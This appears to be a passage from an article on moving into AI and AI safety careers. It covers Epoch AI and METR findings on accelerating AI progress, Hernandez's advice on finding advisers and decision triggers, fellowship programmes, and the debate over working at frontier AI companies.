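Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, now regularly updates the trends Hernandez measured. Its *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, puts growth in training compute for leading language models at fivefold a year since 2020, half the rate Hernandez and Amodei found for 2012 to 2018. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, and AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying those rates gives about 5.2-fold growth a year, so Hernandez's split into spending and hardware still accounts for the growth in compute.

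The group also has an output measure, which Hernandez lacked in 2020. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. The best score rose by about 6 points a year among ordinary language models, and has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, a difference of less than two months' progress at the current rate.

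Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, including this index and the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. This evidence is hard to reconcile with the view that progress is slow, although a sceptic could still object that benchmarks contain too many problems with clear answers.

The newest question is how much AI is speeding up its own development. Hernandez said in 2023 that algorithmic progress needed exponentially more scientists and engineers, and would slow when the field ran out of talented people to recruit. AI systems that do research could remove that limit. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, looked for signs that AI was speeding up research at the company Hernandez had joined. METR's staff spent eleven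 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up was only 1.4 times. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

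Outsiders can't fully check that estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Hernandez and Brown had worked mainly with public networks and a public collection of photographs, so anyone with a few graphics cards could repeat most of their measurements.

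## Advice for people moving in from industry

Hernandez aimed his 2020 career advice mainly at software engineers and people with doctorates in other technical fields. His team at OpenAI needed research engineers, who build systems for running many experiments quickly and who reimplement other people's models reliably. He told Koehler and colleagues that research engineers had often been software engineers or computer scientists elsewhere, had taught themselves some machine learning, and "at some point made a jump". Research scientists were more likely to have doctorates and to do theoretical work.

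Hernandez gave no separate advice to data scientists, although he had been one, so how his advice applies to them has to be inferred. A data scientist who has designed experiments and found ways to measure vague things has already practised much of what he did at OpenAI. One who mostly writes database queries probably has to learn more engineering first. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives free career advice, says in its guide *AI safety technical research* that programming is central to all experimental safety research.

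### Finding someone to guide the work

Hernandez described an AI researcher as someone whose research another person wants to oversee for at least an hour a week. A newcomer can work towards that in small steps. She can look among her friends, and their friends, for someone who does the work she wants to do, then email that person to ask what she should learn in the next one to three months and how far she seems to be from her goal.

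After that she learns what the adviser suggested and comes back with something to show. If it looks promising, the adviser mentions a few vague ideas that would be interesting for somebody to try. She tries one and returns a month later, then after two weeks, then every week, until the adviser can say, in Hernandez's words, "you kind of work for me now".

The adviser risks half an hour at the start and gives more time only after seeing results. Hernandez thought the newcomer gained even more, because people who choose their own reading can study hard for a long time without learning anything that makes a researcher want to supervise them. When Koehler worried that a complete beginner would waste everyone's time, Hernandez replied that a first conversation should be about what to learn.

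Hernandez gave the example of his friend Tom Brown, who got advice on what to study from Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, and eventually worked there full time. Hernandez had found his own job in much the same way.

Hernandez later gave Clearer Thinking advice about friendship that also fits this route. When he got on with someone at a party, he preferred to get their contact details, plan the next step and accept the risk of rejection, as he would if he were recruiting them to Anthropic, instead of leaving a second meeting to chance as people often do. A busy researcher is unlikely to chase a stranger, so the newcomer has to follow up.

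Hernandez named other ways into the field. Many research engineers start by reimplementing published models, which gives them a known result to check their code against. 80,000 Hours quotes a rough test from Google DeepMind's safety team, which would probably interview an engineer who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic set a different test, which was whether someone could, with a few weeks' work, add a complex feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. OpenAI's Fellows programme often took people with doctorates in other fields who had studied machine learning on their own for at least a couple of months.

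Koehler doubted that a government would ever hire someone the way OpenAI had hired Hernandez. He suggested starting at an organisation that takes people on informally and moving to more formal ones later, perhaps after a quick credential such as a master's degree in public policy. He had never seen anyone with a chip design background working in policy, so he thought a chip designer with that degree would soon be one of the best-qualified people in AI hardware policy. He called the idea speculative, but 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* still listed hardware among its AI career paths in September 2026.

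### Deciding whether to move

Hernandez suggested that before people argue about how likely AI is to transform the world, they ask how likely it would have to be for them to do anything differently. He called this probability a decision boundary. For someone choosing a career, he proposed asking what chance of AI transforming science within ten years would be enough to make them want to work on AI. By transforming science, he meant doing the work of an Einstein or a Turing, or helping many more people to do it.

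Nobody knows the true chance, but people can decide, based on what they care about, how high it would have to be to change their decision. If their threshold is 5% and the experts they trust give estimates between 10% and 50%, they can stop worrying about which expert is right.

Koehler objected that a boundary also depends on facts people may not have, such as what they would give up by acting. Hernandez agreed that such questions remain. For someone considering a career change, one is whether they would do useful work. If their chance of doing so halves, the probability of transformation needed to justify the same sacrifice doubles.

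When the evidence is too thin for a decision, Hernandez recommended choosing in advance an event that would trigger one. Allan Dafoe, who went on to work on AI policy, had decided to ignore AI until it beat humans at Go. Koehler pointed out that someone might reach the trigger and find it less impressive than expected. Hernandez acknowledged that risk but thought that people without a trigger look back at each advance and believe they expected it all along. He suggested treating a trigger as an 80 or 90% commitment. He also advised people who think AI progress is fast to describe what slow progress would look like over the next five years, so that they would recognise it.

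AI's progress at Go did prompt others to act. In a May 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, its co-founder Benjamin Todd recalled that the organisation made a small call for people to work on AI around the time AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Todd almost wished he had followed it more himself, since people who did are often in senior positions now. He didn't say how many others had followed it without success.

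Hernandez's last tool is for choosing between options. He distrusted long lists of pros and cons because they make all considerations look equally important, when a few usually matter much more than the rest. He tried to combine the items until only one to three were left. For example, interesting work, pleasant colleagues and a short commute all affect how good an ordinary day is, so he would ask which job offers better days.

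Suppose that in 2020 a data scientist at a bank decides that a 10% chance of AI transforming science within ten years would be enough for her to move into the field. She thinks the chance is about 4%, so she stays. She writes down that she will reconsider when an AI system can take unfamiliar data and a question in plain English and produce an analysis she would accept from a junior colleague.

Three years later, one does. She is tempted to dismiss it, but she rereads her note, sees that she once thought it would mean a lot, and raises her estimate to 15%. She finds an adviser, spends nine months learning, and gets an offer from a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The work there is more interesting and she likes the people, but the commute is longer and the pay is 30% lower. She decides that her days would be better at the nonprofit and her work more useful, which leaves whether those gains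 are worth the pay cut. She has savings and no children, and decides they are. A colleague with a mortgage could go through the same steps and reasonably stay at the bank.

### What he told senior people in 2023

By August 2023 Hernandez had widened his advice. He told Clearer Thinking that any software engineer or security specialist who was competent enough could already be useful without knowing anything about AI. Laboratories run large distributed systems, in which many computers work on one task, and people who can build or protect these systems can be hired almost anywhere. For less technical people, he suggested policy, operations and management.

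Hernandez aimed his pitch mostly at senior people. Some of his friends had run companies or sold them for a lot of money, and he tried to persuade them to take management jobs that others might see as a demotion, or to do technical work with nobody reporting to them. He left it to 80,000 Hours to advise people who would find the change harder.

Hernandez also disliked the usual way of recruiting people, telling them that AI might end the world and that they are obliged to help. He had seen people respond by becoming defensive and reasoning badly. He preferred to talk about meaning, which he said had been worth ten or a hundred times any sacrifice he had made. Almost everyone believes they would say yes if the president asked them and four others to stop an asteroid, he said, but real calls are harder to recognise because they look more like a job that needs 500 people and that 10,000 are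 able to do.

This is probably good advice for the people he had in mind, who could afford a pay cut and would have many jobs to choose from if the move went wrong. It is weaker evidence of how other people would feel, because Hernandez found the work meaningful and stayed in it, and people who were disappointed are less likely to go on a podcast to recruit others.

### Getting in now

The evidence for the gradual route is a handful of successes. Hernandez said he had seen it work, but nobody counted the people who asked for advice and never heard back. The route also favours people with connections. Brown's adviser had co-founded the company, and Hernandez acknowledged that researchers were more receptive to people they somewhat knew. There were other ways in even then. His teammate Tom Henighan became excited about applying to OpenAI after listening to a podcast.

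Fellowships now offer something similar to people without such friends. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* advertises twelve weeks of research with a mentor, who may work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Fellows get a $15,000 stipend, housing and $12,000 for compute. MATS has trained 446 people in four years. For comparison, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were doing technical work on existential risks from AI in 2022.

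About 80% of MATS alumni work in AI safety or security. That doesn't show how much the programme helped them, because it picks people who were already likely to succeed. MATS accepted about 5% of applicants for summer 2026, according to *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*. SPAR, which is easier to get into, took about 20% of those who applied to three to five of its projects in autumn 2025. The roadmap suggests starting smaller, with a three-day hackathon or a 30-hour project, and then using a part-time online fellowship to get a first strong result. Such fellowships are unpaid, but someone with a job in industry may be able to do one without quitting.

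Some programmes suit the experienced people Hernandez addressed in 2023. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists an Anthropic Residency that pays established technical leaders to do research for six weeks to six months, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and a course for technical people moving into policy. Most of the programmes on the map require neither a doctorate nor publications in machine learning. Application windows are short, so cleverhack advises filling in expression-of-interest forms when nothing is open.

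The work has changed more than the ways into the field. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, while engineers increasingly directed and reviewed its work. Reimplementing a paper is still a good way to learn, but it probably impresses employers less when an AI system can write much of the code. A newcomer now has more reason to show that she chose an experiment worth running and can tell whether the result is right. Data scientists may find this easier than engineers who have always worked from someone else's specification.

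Technical work is also a smaller part of what employers say they need. Todd told 80,000 Hours that many organisations in its surveys were short of operations staff, such as managers, accountants and recruiters. He also saw large shortages in communications and policy, and thought people with no AI background could move into such roles in a couple of months. 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people switch into technical research from other quantitative fields in under a year, but warns that others may need several years to prepare, partly because the field has too few managers to supervise them.

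How long to prepare depends on how soon AI can automate AI research. Todd described three possibilities: it happens within a couple of years, it happens in the early 2030s, or progress plateaus, possibly for decades. He thought young people should generally plan for the middle case, because ten years of experience could make them far more influential. Established people have less to gain from waiting and can plan for the earliest case.

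Newcomers still rely on conversations. Madeleine L collected the advice in *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)* (2026) mainly from one-to-one meetings at a conference in Oxford, and summed it up as "Do things. Ideally with other people." This is close to Hernandez's reasoning that people learn a field fastest when they hold views others can correct.

### Whether to join a frontier laboratory

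Hernandez wanted to speed up safety work more than capabilities work, but someone who takes his 2023 advice could easily do the opposite. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, updated August 2024) argues that the overwhelming majority of jobs at the companies building the most capable models help those companies build more powerful AI sooner. An engineer who keeps the largest training runs going clearly does this. The job of a security engineer who stops thieves from copying a model is much easier to defend, though both engineers fit Hernandez's description of useful people without AI expertise.

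The guide's overall verdict is "it's complicated". It rates some safety, policy and security jobs at these companies among the most valuable anywhere, because staff get stronger models, more compute and better information than outsiders. It doesn't accept "somebody else would do it anyway" as an excuse for taking a harmful job, since the company presumably chose the person it thought would do it best. It warns that high pay and new colleagues can change people's minds or keep them from leaving when they think they should.

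In 2020, Koehler asked Hernandez whether success in AI hardware would leave less time to make AI safe. He replied that a similar argument would count against most AI research. He said a world that could coordinate to slow AI down "sounds amazing", but he thought it was too far off to factor into his plans.

Six years later, slowing AI progress is still a long way off, but people can now work towards it, and some are making plans around it. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that even holding progress at today's pace could be a win, and that the technical means to do so can be built. Political will is missing, as is legal protection for companies that agree to restrain themselves together. Benton expects little political will while outsiders can't see what the companies are doing, and is joining METR to work on independent checks.

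Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, explained his reasons for joining Anthropic in November 2025. He was going to help design Claude's character, a job that suited him and that he could do best there. He also thought leading AI companies were unusually well placed to do some important things, such as sharing credible evidence of danger and supporting good regulation. His best guess was that Anthropic did more good than harm. He was less sure of this than he wanted to be, but he didn't think it alone decided whether he should join, because his own work could be worth doing even if the company's overall effect was bad.

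Carlsmith thought there was at least a 10% chance that this technology would destroy humanity's future. He believed that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that no company should be imposing such a risk on everyone. He also worried that Anthropic was already absorbing too many safety researchers. Critics urged him to refuse shares in the company, because a safety decision could then cost him a lot of money. He accepted them for the time being, partly to donate some of the proceeds and partly for his own security, and admitted that they might bias him.

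Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that key staff who stayed had publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe. A month later Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped create modern AI, asked safety-minded employees to leave in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He conceded that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but argued that their safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes gives way to work that makes the next model easier to ship.

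Bengio also wrote that he had ignored warnings for years because he loved his work and believed what he needed to believe to continue. That is a serious problem for Hernandez's advice to follow meaning, since people can find deep meaning in work that does harm. Hernandez was inviting people into an industry that employed him, but Bengio has an interest too. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safe AI and needs staff, and he reported that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

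Bengio's argument is strongest against jobs that mainly make models more capable, and 80,000 Hours largely agrees about those. It is less convincing for jobs that can only be done inside an AI company, such as testing a model before anyone else has access to it. Experience there can also be useful later. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives the example of Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute.

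Leaving is harder than it looks from outside, and Hernandez's triggers could help. Carlsmith had already set one for himself. If working at Anthropic kept him from writing publicly as much as he wanted, he would see that as a strong reason to leave. Someone coming from industry could write down similar conditions before starting, while another job is still easy to imagine.
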